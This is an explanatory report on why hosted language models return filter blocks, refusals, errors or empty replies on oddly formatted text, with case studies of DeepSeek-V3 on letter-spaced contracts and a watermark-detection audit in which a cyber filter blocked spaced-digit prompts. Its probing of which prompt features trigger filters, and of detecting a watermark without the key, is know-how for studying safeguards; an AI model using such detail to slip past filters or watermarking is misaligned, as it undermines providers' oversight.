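# Refusals and errors that language models give on oddly formatted text, and how they distort benchmark scores

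## How a request to a hosted language model can end without an answer

A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers. People send it text over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API), and see only what the whole service returns. This is usually an answer, but sometimes it is a refusal, an error message or nothing at all, even when the text is harmless. During 2026, some testers had this happen with oddly formatted text, such as words split into single letters, digits with spaces between them, and puzzles in bare symbols. The reason for a missing answer matters to anyone who measures what models can do, because benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with known answers) often score a missing reply as a wrong one.

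*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on 600 logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. It scored the facts each model recovered using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves facts out or adds wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.023, and the next lowest model scored 0.573. But a content filter, a program separate from the model that inspects text and can stop a request, had ended 585 of Fable 5.1's 600 requests, and one more had failed in transit. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered. Its overall score is therefore roughly the share of puzzles it answered, since 14 divided by 600 is 0.023. Fourteen answers are too few to show how Fable 5.1 would have done on the rest, and Eisner treats the score as a lower bound.

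### The path of a request

Services differ, and some run their filters alongside the model instead of in front of it, so the order given here is a simplification.

A request first reaches a gateway, the front server that checks the user's key, the form of the request and how many requests the user has already sent. The gateway can reject a request because a field is malformed or traffic is too heavy. It reports this with an HTTP status code, a three-digit number that indicates the outcome of a web request. A code of 200 means success, codes from 400 to 499 indicate a problem with the request, and codes from 500 upward indicate a fault on the server. A request can also fail early because it is too long. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could compare documents with spaces inserted inside words. They lost a small number of documents on GPT-5.2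 to API errors because the prompts exceeded the length limit.

An input filter then inspects the prompt. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, classification models grade the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the filter blocks any prompt above the chosen severity. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a request goes through unfiltered if the filter is down or too slow, so repeated tests of the same text may not all be filtered.

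The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model processes, which are often words or parts of words. This step rarely stops a request by itself, but it determines the text's length in tokens, so text that splits into many short tokens reaches a length limit sooner.

Once the model starts generating, it can write a refusal, end its turn immediately, or reach its output limit before it writes an answer. This limit is the maximum number of tokens for a reply, and hidden reasoning may count toward it.

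An output filter may inspect the reply, sometimes while the model is still writing. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 blocked replies from Claude Fable 5 on one medical test. Of these, 266 contained no text, which is consistent with a block before generation. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the block came after the model had started writing.

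A timeout or a broken connection can still lose the reply on its way back. The reply may also come from a different model, because developers can set up a fallback model that takes over when a filter blocks the request to the first. The response names the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and a tester who ignores that field may credit one model with another's work. Okonkwo and colleagues checked the field on all 1,945 items that Fable 5 had refused across their eight benchmarks and found that it named Fable 5 every time.

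### The kinds of non-answer and how APIs report them

In Eisner's results, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 445 of the 600 items and Moonshot's Kimi K3 answered 443, but their other requests failed for different reasons. Filters stopped 155 of Sonnet 5's requests, while Kimi K3 lost 157 to transport failures and none to filters.

A *filter block* is a request that a content filter ends. It is easy to misread, because providers report it in different ways and sometimes under a name that suggests something else. Anthropic returns a successful response, HTTP 200, with a stop reason of "refusal". The stop reason is the field that records why output ended; other providers call it the finish reason. A category gives the policy area:

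- "cyber", for help with malware or exploits
- "bio", for biological harm
- "frontier_llm", for help in developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", for prompts that ask the model to print its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", for other policy areas

The category can also be blank. Anthropic acknowledges that benign work can trigger all of these categories except "reasoning_extraction", for which it gives no such warning.

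Testers have recorded blocks in other forms. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the next state of a software environment, accessed Claude models through an OpenAI-format interface, where the same blocks appeared as "content_filter". Zhao and Lin (2026) recorded how blocks from three vendors looked in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of AI agents doing office work. Two Chinese providers blocked requests in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), in which models play a guessing game over encyclopedia articles. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), OpenAI rejected four requests to GPT-6 Luna as possible policy violations, and each got a valid answer when the testers sent it again.

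| Service | What comes back after a filter block | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | HTTP 200, stop reason "refusal", usually with a category | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, through an OpenAI-style interface | Finish reason "content_filter" | *GlobeBench* |
| Azure, prompt blocked | HTTP 400, error code "content_filter" | Microsoft |
| Azure, output blocked | HTTP 200, finish reason "content_filter" | Microsoft |
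| OpenAI | HTTP 400, error code "invalid_prompt" | *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity filter | Failed call with a message about "possible cybersecurity risk" | Zhao and Lin |
| Google Gemini | Fixed message: "This request was blocked by Gemini's filters" | Zhao and Lin |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.3) | HTTP 400, error code 1301 | *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* |
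| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | HTTP 400, message that the request "was considered high risk" | *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* |

The status code alone therefore does not show whether a request was blocked. HTTP 400 can mean a malformed request or a block, and HTTP 200 can mean an answer or a block. A monitor that counts only errors will miss all of Anthropic's blocks, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, and in batch jobs a blocked request is even marked as "succeeded". The signal also does not identify the text that triggered the block. *GlobeBench* reports that 3,674 of its 3,696 blocks cited cyber content, but that the part of each item that triggered the filter could not be determined.

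A *model refusal* is a reply in which the model itself declines in words. It arrives as ordinary text with no special field, so testers usually search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of 67 replies flagged by this method, of which 63 were refusals and four were real answers with the phrase in the middle. The check does not show how many refusals the search missed. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, also used phrase matching, but counted Azure's filter blocks as refusals too. The outcome is the same for a user, but in a study of how models behave, this rule attributes to OpenAI's o4-mini a refusal that the model never wrote.

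A *transport failure* is a request lost to a server error, a timeout or a broken connection. Rate-limit rejections (HTTP 429) are similar, because the volume of traffic causes them, not the content of the prompt. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, had three timeouts and one rate-limit rejection among 7,952 results.

An *empty reply* completes without an error or a block but contains no answer text. In *GlobeBench*, 90 replies were still empty or faulty after a retry. In 86 of them, the model had used its entire output budget of 65,536 tokens, so the finish reason was "length". According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude also sometimes produces only two or three tokens with no content and stops with "end_turn", the normal signal for a finished reply. This typically happens after it receives the result of a tool call.

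An *unreadable answer* contains text, but the scoring program cannot extract an answer from it. *AusClinBench* had six. Two came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, and in both it gave two data objects, the second correcting the first, where the program expected one.

### Tokens and the effect of spaces

Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from large amounts of ordinary text, so common words tend to get a token of their own. A word with spaces inserted into it no longer matches that token. Tong and colleagues measure how heavily a text is split by its fragmentation rate, the share of gaps between letters inside words where a space has been inserted. "International" has 13 letters and so 12 gaps. The table assumes that the tokenizer encodes the whole word as one token and each fragment as one token, and that it joins every space to the fragment after it.

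| Text | Fragmentation rate | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| international | 0 | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| int er nation al | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| i n t e r n a t i o n a l | 1 | 25 | 13 | 1.9 |

Characters per token is the length of a text in characters divided by its number of tokens. In the bottom row, almost every token is a space plus one letter, so the value is just under 2. A person still reads the same word, but the model receives 13 tokens instead of one, as does any filter with a similar tokenizer.

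Token entropy describes how varied the tokens are. The formula is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the text's tokens that are token t, and the sum runs over all the different tokens. The result is in bits. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of 0, and a text with n different tokens, all equally common, has an entropy of log₂ n.

Take "to be or not to be", and ignore the difference that real tokenizers make between a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space. The phrase has 18 characters and 6 tokens, or 3 characters per token. "To" and "be" each make up 2/6 of the tokens, "or" and "not" 1/6 each:

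H = 2 × (1/3) × log₂ 3 + 2 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 ≈ 1.92 bits

With a space between every two letters, the phrase becomes 13 single letters in 25 characters, or 1.9 characters per token. The letter o occurs four times, t three times, b and e twice each, and n and r once each. The same formula now gives about 2.41 bits.

Here spacing raises the entropy, because the phrase has only four different words but six different letters. In a long document, spacing lowers it, because 26 letters can yield at most log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, while whole words from a contract with a large vocabulary can yield well over that. Partly broken text is the most varied, since it mixes intact words with fragments of many shapes. Tong and colleagues found that entropy first rose and then fell as the fragmentation rate went from 0 to 1 in legal contracts, computer code and collections of math problems. They used cl100k_base,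 a tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-4. Other models split text differently, so these values are only approximate for Claude or Gemini models.

### From replies to a score

A program called a harness sends the model each benchmark item, looks for the answer in the reply, compares it with the answer key and averages the scores. The search usually follows a fixed pattern. For math problems, Tong and colleagues asked each model to end with a set phrase and the result. If the phrase was missing, their program took the last number in the reply.

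Fallback rules like that one recover correct answers given in the wrong format, but they can also turn a non-answer into an answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* describes how its harness failed to discard replies that had hit the output limit. The harness checked for the stop reason "max_tokens", but Google's Gemini returns "MAX_TOKENS", so the check never matched. The program then extracted stray questions and numbers from unfinished reasoning and played them as moves. This spoiled 96 calls in 33 of 68 games. At the largest size, Gemini appeared to lose all eight games; after a repair and a rerun at a medium setting, it won six.

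Even when the harness recognizes a non-answer, the benchmark needs a rule for scoring it. *GlobeBench* counts its 3,786 unanswered items as failures, because a simulator that returns nothing is useless. *AusClinBench* excludes timeouts, a rate-limit rejection and unreadable replies from its score. The first rule gives an all-item score and the second an answered-only score, and the two can differ widely for a model that a filter often blocks.

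## DeepSeek-V3 and contracts broken into single letters

In May 2026, Tong and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, almost stopped working on legal contracts when they were broken into single letters. Certain contracts repeatedly produced errors or refusals. The researchers conjectured that a content filter was reacting to how often each character occurred and in what patterns.

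The study makes that conjecture in one sentence of an appendix. It mostly examines how broken-up text makes models worse at their task even when nothing blocks them. Anyone looking for blocks has to separate them from errors caused by this loss of ability.

### How the researchers broke up the text

Stray spaces often appear inside words when software extracts text from scanned pages or PDF files. To imitate this, Tong and colleagues wrote a program that inserts a space between each pair of adjacent characters in a word with a set probability. They used eleven probabilities, or fragmentation rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The program leaves the existing spaces between words unchanged, so at a rate of 1 "the cat" becomes "t h e c a t", and nothing marks where one word ends and the next begins.

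The sample contained 100 documents from each of three sources. The contracts came from CUAD, a collection of commercial agreements from US securities filings. The code came from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software. Each math document combined 80 problems and their solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

In the absence detection task, a model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and had to list the missing lines. In the insertion detection task, the copy contained extra lines, and the model had to list those. Each prompt contained both versions, so it was about twice as long as the document.

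A listed line counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly, apart from capital letters. The score was Micro-F1, which combines the correct lines (TP), the wrongly listed lines (FP) and the missed lines (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a contract lacks 20 lines and the model lists 18, of which 15 are right. It has listed 3 wrong lines and missed 5, so its score is 30/38, or about 0.79.

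Tong and colleagues repeated the random splitting with three seeds (starting values for a random number generator). They deleted or inserted the same lines at every rate, so a change in score could not come from an easier choice of lines. At a rate of 1, the seeds make no difference because every gap receives a space.

### The U-shaped curve

The researchers tested eight model variants: Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.2, each with and without a thinking mode, plus Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-4.1-Fast and Qwen3-Plus. The scores of Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku fell to a minimum at moderate rates and then partly recovered as the text approached single letters. Tong and colleagues call this U-shaped curve the "Text Uncanny Valley", after the idea that almost-human robots are more unsettling than plainly mechanical ones. Grok-4.1-Fast's scores fell roughly steadily as the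 text broke up, and Qwen3-Plus scored poorly with no consistent trend.

In absence detection, GPT-5.2 had the flattest curve and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the deepest valley. Claude's valley also came at a higher fragmentation rate than those of the other two models. The valley was usually deeper for math documents than for contracts. On code, scores rose slightly at first, perhaps because a few spaces help divide long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword".

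The effect was weaker for insertion detection. The clearest case was Claude 4.5 Haiku on math documents, where the score fell from about 0.95 to 0.75 and then recovered. Thinking mode, in which a model reasons before it answers, did not remove the valley. It raised GPT-5.2's scores on contracts at all rates but mostly did not help Gemini.

The recovery also shows that filters on hosted models did not, in general, block requests with spaced letters. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku could score at a rate of 1 only because their services let fully spaced text through. This does not establish what happened to DeepSeek-V3.

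### Two ways of processing text

Tong and colleagues explain the curve with two modes of processing. A model processes ordinary text as whole words or large parts of words, and works out the meaning of fully spaced text from the sequence of letters. At moderate rates, the text mixes whole words, odd fragments and single letters, and neither mode works well.

The researchers tested this account in several ways. Examples should help if the models did not understand the task, so they put three worked examples of fragmented text before the contracts they gave to Gemini. The valley in the scores stayed where it was, and in some conditions the score fell.

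Tong and colleagues then made the splitting more regular by letting the program insert a space only after the first character of each word. This greatly weakened the U-shape on contracts and math documents, though Claude 4.5 Haiku still recovered a little at the highest setting. On code, the scores of all three models rose steadily. The researchers conclude that the irregularity of the splitting, not the amount, causes the U-shape.

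The test does not support so strong a conclusion. A five-letter word has four gaps between letters, so inserting one space per word gives a fragmentation rate of only 0.25. The regular version never came close to splitting words into single letters, and it differed from the random version in the amount of fragmentation as well as its regularity.

Replacing the single spaces between words with two spaces, or with a space and a tab, had almost no effect on performance. The text still contained many unusual spaces, so this is good evidence that the damage comes from breaking words apart.

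They also gave the models 500 single math problems, which are much shorter than the documents and require no line-by-line comparison. Gemini still showed a clear U-shape. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their best scores at every rate, so both could read heavily broken text when the task was short.

Token entropy, which measures how varied the tokens are, provides weaker evidence. Tong and colleagues expected it to peak near the fragmentation rate where scores were lowest, but it peaked at a lower rate. They take this as a sign that the word-based method fails before the letter-based method starts to work well. That is possible, but they could not check it directly because they had no access to the models' internal activity.

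*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The researchers gave these models GSM8K problems with every character as its own token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, and Llama3.1-70B's from 93.6% to 88.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Larger models can therefore read text letter by letter quite well.

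In another experiment, Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter A after every character, and the accuracy of Qwen3-30B dropped to 3.2%, lower than with two As after every character. The tokenizer had often merged the single As with neighboring letters into misleading tokens. When the researchers forced it to treat each character separately, the anomaly disappeared. This fits the idea that irregular fragments are harder for a model to process than a uniform string of letters.

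### The failures on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 scored poorly throughout and often gave invalid output at high fragmentation rates. On contracts, certain documents also "consistently" triggered "internal errors or refusals" as the rate rose, and at a rate of 1 the model was "almost entirely non-functional". Tong and colleagues left its contract results at that rate out of all their figures and analyses.

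Some evidence supports the researchers' conjecture that a content filter caused the failures. The same documents kept failing, whereas a temporary server fault would tend to hit different documents on different attempts. The researchers also recognized length errors from GPT-5.2, so they would probably have noticed if DeepSeek had returned a plain message that a prompt was too long.

DeepSeek also has a filter, a "risk control system" separate from the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, compares its models with and without this system. On safety tests, the system cut DeepSeek-V3's rate of unsafe replies from around 15% to around 5%. With it on, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 rejected around 25% of the test questions. The questions were meant to draw out harmful replies, so these figures do not show how the system treats a harmless contract with spaces between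 its letters.

But Tong and colleagues do not report the details that would identify the cause, such as error codes or messages, the number of failures, or the lengths of the documents that failed. They say they reached each model through its API, but several companies host DeepSeek-V3, and they do not say which one they used.

The paper also reports no control for DeepSeek-V3 using short fragmented texts, which would have shown whether spacing alone triggered the errors. It gives results on single math problems only for Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku. If a filter reacted to character distribution alone, fully spaced code and math documents should also have failed, but the DeepSeek-V3 curve in the appendix covers only contracts, so the results don't show whether they did.

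The phrase "errors or refusals" could mean a filter block, a refusal written by the model, or a transport failure. An error code would have narrowed this down, though perhaps not completely. DeepSeek's list of error codes, *错误码*, includes 400 for a malformed request, 500 for an internal server fault and 503 for an overloaded server, but has no separate code for a content filter or an overlong prompt. Moonshot uses code 400 for both, but the accompanying text differs. Kimi's *Error codes* lists the type "content_filter" for a block and the message "Input token length too long" for an overlong prompt.

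If "internal errors" meant code 500, a filter might not have caused the failures. Zhang (2025), in *Internal error when calling Azure Deepseek API*, complained of many 500 errors in one day from a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud. Zhang did not describe the prompts, so the complaint shows only that a host of this model sometimes returned many such errors.

### Whether the prompts were too long

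Spacing out the letters adds tokens, so it may have pushed the contracts past the service's context length, a limit that usually covers the prompt and the reply together. Tong and colleagues note that many of their documents, especially the contracts, needed a context length of 32,000 tokens or more.

A rough calculation shows what spacing does to a prompt of that size. Assume that ordinary English averages 4.5 characters per token, and that a typical word has five letters and a space after it:

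- 32,000 tokens × 4.5 characters = 144,000 characters
- 144,000 characters ÷ 6 = 24,000 words
- 24,000 words × 5 letters = 120,000 letters

When a space separates each letter from the next, each letter becomes roughly one token, so the prompt grows about 3.75 times, from 32,000 to 120,000 tokens. The exact number depends on DeepSeek's tokenizer and the wording of the contracts.

Whether 120,000 tokens exceeded the model's limit depends on when and where the researchers ran it. In March 2025 the reseller PiAPI listed a context length of 64,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3 in its *Deepseek Models*. In August 2025 DeepSeek announced an updated model, V3.1, and a context length of 128,000 tokens for its API. Google Cloud also hosts a later version, V3.2, and lists its limit as 163,840 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models, which replaced V3.2 on its API in April 2026, accept 1 million tokens, according to DeepSeek's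 *Models & Pricing*.

The last column of the table divides each limit by 3.75 to give the longest ordinary prompt that would still fit if every letter were spaced out, with no room left for a reply.

| Service | Context length in tokens | Longest ordinary prompt that fits at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 64,000 | about 17,000 |
| DeepSeek API from August 2025 until V4 | 128,000 | about 34,000 |
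| DeepSeek-V3.2 on Google Cloud | 163,840 | about 44,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1,000,000 | about 267,000 |

The 128,000-token limit is the most likely one. The study appeared in May 2026 and includes GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, both released in December 2025. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the API name "deepseek-chat" pointed to V3.2 from December 1, 2025 until April 24, 2026. If Tong and colleagues used that name during those months, they tested V3.2, not the original DeepSeek-V3. A third-party listing, Sim's *DeepSeek V3*, still gave a context length of 128,000 tokens on April 1, 2026.

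At that limit, a 32,000-token prompt would fit after spacing, with about 8,000 tokens left for the reply. Prompts longer than about 34,000 tokens before spacing would not fit. Many of the contracts were probably near or above that length, since Tong and colleagues identify contracts as the documents that needed 32,000 tokens or more.

Length would also explain why failures increased with the fragmentation rate and kept affecting the same documents. A five-letter word breaks into 1 + 4r pieces on average, where r is the fragmentation rate. Each piece takes at least one token, so a text of W such words needs at least about W(1 + 4r) tokens. A prompt of 60,000 tokens, or about 45,000 words, fits within the 128,000-token limit as ordinary text but exceeds it once r reaches about 0.46. From that rate upward, it would fail whichever random seed the program used. A shorter contract would start to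 fail only at a higher fragmentation rate, or would never fail.

But length does not easily explain why the model failed on nearly all contracts at a rate of 1. Tong and colleagues report that documents across all three sources average several thousand tokens. Each prompt contains two copies of the document, the second missing a tenth of its lines, so a contract of 8,000 tokens would give a prompt of about 15,000. Fully spaced, that prompt would have about 57,000 tokens, which fits even the 64,000-token limit of early 2025. Nearly all the contracts would have to be much longer than the average document for length to explain almost every failure. They may have been, but the researchers do not report contract lengths separately.

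The length of the reply may also have caused trouble. The correct answer is the missing lines, which keep their inserted spaces in the researchers' worked examples. At a rate of 1, the answer to a 32,000-token prompt would grow to about 6,300 tokens. *DeepSeek V3.2*, another third-party listing, gives a maximum output of 8,000 tokens, and PiAPI listed a default of 4,000 for the earlier version, which developers could raise. An answer over the limit would break off early, which would lower the score or produce invalid output but would not normally cause an error.

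Length is therefore a strong possible explanation for the failures on the longest contracts, but a weaker one for the collapse at a rate of 1. Both explanations may be true, as some requests could have been too long and others blocked.

### Evidence from short texts and public weights

The closest thing to a control comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who wanted to stop people from using language models to cheat in online exams. They inserted an invisible control character after every visible character of a problem. A person sees no difference, but when the text is copied into a model, half the characters are noise and the word "the" becomes six tokens.

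This text has a more unusual character distribution than a contract with extra spaces. Yet DeepSeek's reasoning model, offered in its API as DeepSeek-Reasoner, solved 88.5% of the GSM8K problems in this form, against 94.4% of the clean versions. If Zhuo and colleagues counted missing replies as wrong, at most 11.5% of the requests in this form were blocked. With three invisible characters after each visible one, the model solved 70.6%.

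These results are evidence against a filter that blocks any text with unusual character statistics. They do not rule out a filter that reacts specifically to spaced letters, or one that applies only to long prompts. A filter might also remove invisible characters before inspecting the text, in which case it would have processed the problems as normal text.

Zhuo and colleagues also found that length and noise do more harm together than either does alone. They placed background text of increasing length before each problem. Without noise, the longest background lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.2% with thinking off. With one invisible character after each visible one, the longest background lowered it from 43.4% to 5.2%. The same effect may explain some of DeepSeek-V3's poor scores on long, broken contracts, but it doesn't explain actual error messages.

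DeepSeek's own records raise a further doubt about the filter. On November 13, 2026, DeepSeek added an optional safety check to its API that reviews the input and output and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. The company presented the check as a feature of its chat app that developers could now use too. This suggests that ordinary API requests did not go through the app's filter before then. The API could still have had a different filter, and another host could have added its own.

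A researcher could settle the question without access to DeepSeek's servers. Tong and colleagues describe all the models in their study as proprietary, but this is wrong for DeepSeek-V3, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents as open-source. The researcher could run the model locally, with no content filter and a known context length, and give it the same spaced contracts. If the local model answered contracts that the hosted service had rejected, something in the service would be at fault. If it also failed, the cause would be the length of the text or the model itself.

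Nobody appears to have published such a test as of December 2026. DeepSeek's current API allows a rougher one, because a developer can send the same contract with the safety check on and then off. That test would use a newer model and possibly a different filter, so it could not show what happened to Tong and colleagues' requests.

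## Claude Fable 5.1 and forty digits written with spaces

Tong and colleagues published no error codes for the failures on DeepSeek-V3. A test of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 had similar failures, but the API labeled each one. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, gave the model a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to write the number without the spaces and then choose a fruit. A content filter blocked 3,875 of the 8,840 requests, or 44%. When the prompt contained the same number without spaces, the filter blocked none of 2,304 requests.

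Each blocked request came back with no text, the stop reason "refusal" and the category "cyber", which belongs to a filter for offensive hacking. The label rules out a server fault, and the prompts were only a few sentences long, so they cannot have exceeded a length limit. But the label does not show what in the prompt triggered the filter, and Desyatirikov's other prompts suggest that the spaces were only part of the cause.

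### Why the prompt contained spaced digits

Desyatirikov wanted to know whether an outsider can detect the watermark in Claude's text, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice between equally suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey". Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check a text for it.

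An outsider without the watermark's key can still look for side effects. If some numbers make the model favor kiwis and others make it favor limes, regardless of the rest of the sentence, a watermark may be responsible. The test requires the model to generate the number itself, because a watermark may not be applied to text that the model merely copies from the prompt. Desyatirikov therefore put spaces in the number, so that the version without spaces first appeared in the reply.

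Each prompt contained an unfinished sentence, such as "I ate" followed by the spaced number. The model had to complete it by choosing at random from plums, limes, dates and kiwis. Desyatirikov used ten openings and nine versions of the number, which differed only in their last digit, from 1 to 9. That made 90 combinations, with 50 answers planned for each.

### Blocks by length, digits and opening words

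Desyatirikov also tried shorter numbers in the same spaced form.

| Digits | Requests, including retries | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4,608 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 28 | 7,104 | 3,400 | 48% |
| 31 | 7,776 | 4,092 | 53% |
| 34 | 3,104 | 1,064 | 34% |
| 40 | 8,840 | 3,875 | 44% |

The higher percentages probably overstate how often the filter blocked a first attempt, because they include retries. Anthropic warns that a blocked request is usually blocked again when it is resent to the same model. For the forty-digit number, the first-attempt rate can be estimated from the control, Claude Haiku 4.5, which received 65 requests for each combination. If Fable 5.1 received the same number in the first round, each final digit had 650 first attempts, and the filter blocked 78 to 177 of them (12% to 27%), depending on the digit.

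Retries do not explain the jump after 25 digits. At 34 digits, Desyatirikov used eight openings and nine final digits, probably with 32 requests for each combination, for a total of 2,304 before retries. Even with retries, the model returned only 2,040 answers. The filter must therefore have blocked at least 264 first attempts, or 11%, compared with 0.1% at 25 digits. The four longer lengths are harder to rank because the number of retries varied and the forty-digit run included two openings that the others left out.

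Character distribution alone explains these differences poorly. Going from 25 to 28 digits adds six characters to a prompt of several hundred, and spaces make up just under half of the number at both lengths. Changing the last digit replaces only one character, yet the most affected final digit had more than twice as many first-round blocks as the least affected. A spread this uneven would almost never occur by chance (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

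The first 39 digits also affected how often the filter blocked requests. Desyatirikov tested eight replacements for them in a pilot and used the one blocked least often. The filter blocked 19% of the 32 pilot requests for this number, but 37% of the 2,304 requests in the full run. Pilots with 24 more candidates found none that was blocked less than 19% of the time. When Desyatirikov tried alternative numbers with 28 and 31 digits, the filter blocked 96% and 84% of 4,500 requests each, too many for any analysis.

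In two further runs, the last digit stayed at 4 while three neighboring digits changed together, from 111, 222 and so on up to 999. The filter blocked 20% of requests when these digits were in positions 28 to 30, where it blocked 444 most often, and 9% when they were in positions 1 to 3. A filter that only counted characters would probably have blocked similar shares in both runs, since the mix of digits was almost the same.

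The ordinary words around the number had an even larger effect. Most of the blocks in the main run occurred on prompts that opened with "I gathered" or "I harvested". If Desyatirikov aimed for 65 answers per combination, the model gave only 356 of 1,170 answers to prompts with these two openings, even after retries, compared with 4,609 of 4,680 for the other eight. Both verbs are common in writing about cyberattacks, where attackers harvest passwords and gather information about a target. This may have made the prompts look more suspicious, but Desyatirikov did not test it.

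### Spaced and compact digits compared

The run with compact digits is the best evidence that the spaces mattered. It used the same number and fruits, and a correct answer looked the same in both runs. So the filter must have reacted to something in the prompt, though the reply could also have played a part. Desyatirikov treats this as an indication, not proof, that the filter's decision was based on the prompt.

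The 44% and zero are not quite comparable, because the compact run left out the openings "I gathered" and "I harvested". A better comparison is with the second forty-digit number, which Desyatirikov ran with spaces on the same eight openings as the compact run. The filter blocked 847 of those 2,304 spaced requests and none of the 2,304 compact ones. The two runs used different digits, but the filter blocked some requests for every spaced forty-digit number that Desyatirikov tried.

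The prompts also differed in their instructions. The spaced version included a note that the digits had spaces between them and an instruction to write them together. The compact version included only an instruction to repeat the sentence and finish it. The filter could have reacted to the spaces, the request to remove them, or both. Desyatirikov reports no control run in which the model had to copy a spaced number with its spaces intact.

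The filter let through 4,602 of the 4,608 prompts with 25 digits, which also had the spaces and the instruction. Neither feature was therefore enough to cause a block.

Spaced digits were not necessary for a block either. Desyatirikov had tried several other prompts before settling on the spaced number:

| What the prompt contained | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Compact digits, mostly one digit repeated | 11 of 3,510 (0.3%) |
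| A description of 12 copies of one digit | 76 of 720 (11%) |
| A description of 24 copies of one digit | 22% |
| A description of 40 copies of one digit | 306 of 1,300 (24%) |
| Four nonsense words, such as "zorp blen kwid tral" | 82 of 720 (11%) |

The descriptions are the most telling case because the filter blocked up to about a quarter of them, even though they were in plain English with normal spacing, had an unremarkable character distribution, and named the digit only once. The nonsense words also had ordinary lengths and spacing, and contained no digits.

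Small changes in wording could greatly affect how often the filter blocked a request. In one task, the model had to write two lines, each with a repeated digit and a fruit. The filter blocked all eight trial requests when the prompt asked for "the digit 7 written twelve times in a row", but none of 936 when it asked for "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 7". The filter still blocked 24% of the prompts that used the second construction to ask for forty copies.

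Most of these blocked prompts asked the model to produce a meaningless string exactly. The filter may treat such tasks as a sign of an attack, since malicious code often contains long strings that mean nothing to a human reader. That would explain why it blocked spaced digits, repeated digits and nonsense words, but not why it allowed the compact forty-digit number, unless it was also reacting to the request to transform the string.

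### The same prompts on other Claude models

Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also received the spaced forty-digit prompts in September. None of the 5,850 requests to Haiku 4.5 or the 2,304 to Sonnet 5 was blocked, so the prompts did not fail on Anthropic's service in general.

For Haiku 4.5, this may only mean that no comparable filter was running. Anthropic's list of models whose filters can decline a request this way includes neither Haiku 4.5 nor Sonnet 5. But the list may be incomplete, because Eisner recorded filter blocks on Sonnet 5 in *EnigmaForge*. If a filter was also running on Sonnet 5 during this audit, it blocked none of the spaced numbers.

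In November, Desyatirikov sent the same prompts to two newer models on the list, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. None of the 2,304 requests to Sonnet 5.5 or the 6,955 to Haiku 5.5 were blocked. This is better evidence that the behavior was specific to Fable 5.1's filter, though Anthropic may have changed its filters in the meantime.

Anthropic made Fable 5.1's filter stricter than those of its less capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because of the model's hacking abilities, and expected the filter to block some benign requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new cyber filter produced 60% fewer false positives than the previous one. Even so, "cyber" was not among the categories for which Anthropic reported few false positives in September. False positives on meaningless digits are therefore unsurprising, although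 their exact trigger is unknown.

Anthropic's apps send a blocked request to another Claude model by default, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Desyatirikov used the API without a fallback model, so every fruit choice came from Fable 5.1.

### How the blocks voided the planned result

Before collecting the main data, Desyatirikov wrote down the rule for deciding whether the test had detected a watermark-like pattern. Such a plan stops a researcher from choosing a favorable analysis afterward, although in this case no outside party recorded its date. The rule had four conditions:

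- The pattern had to be statistically significant on Fable 5.1, with p below 0.01.
- It had to be absent on Haiku 4.5, with p above 0.05.
- The models' choices could not have collapsed onto one fruit.
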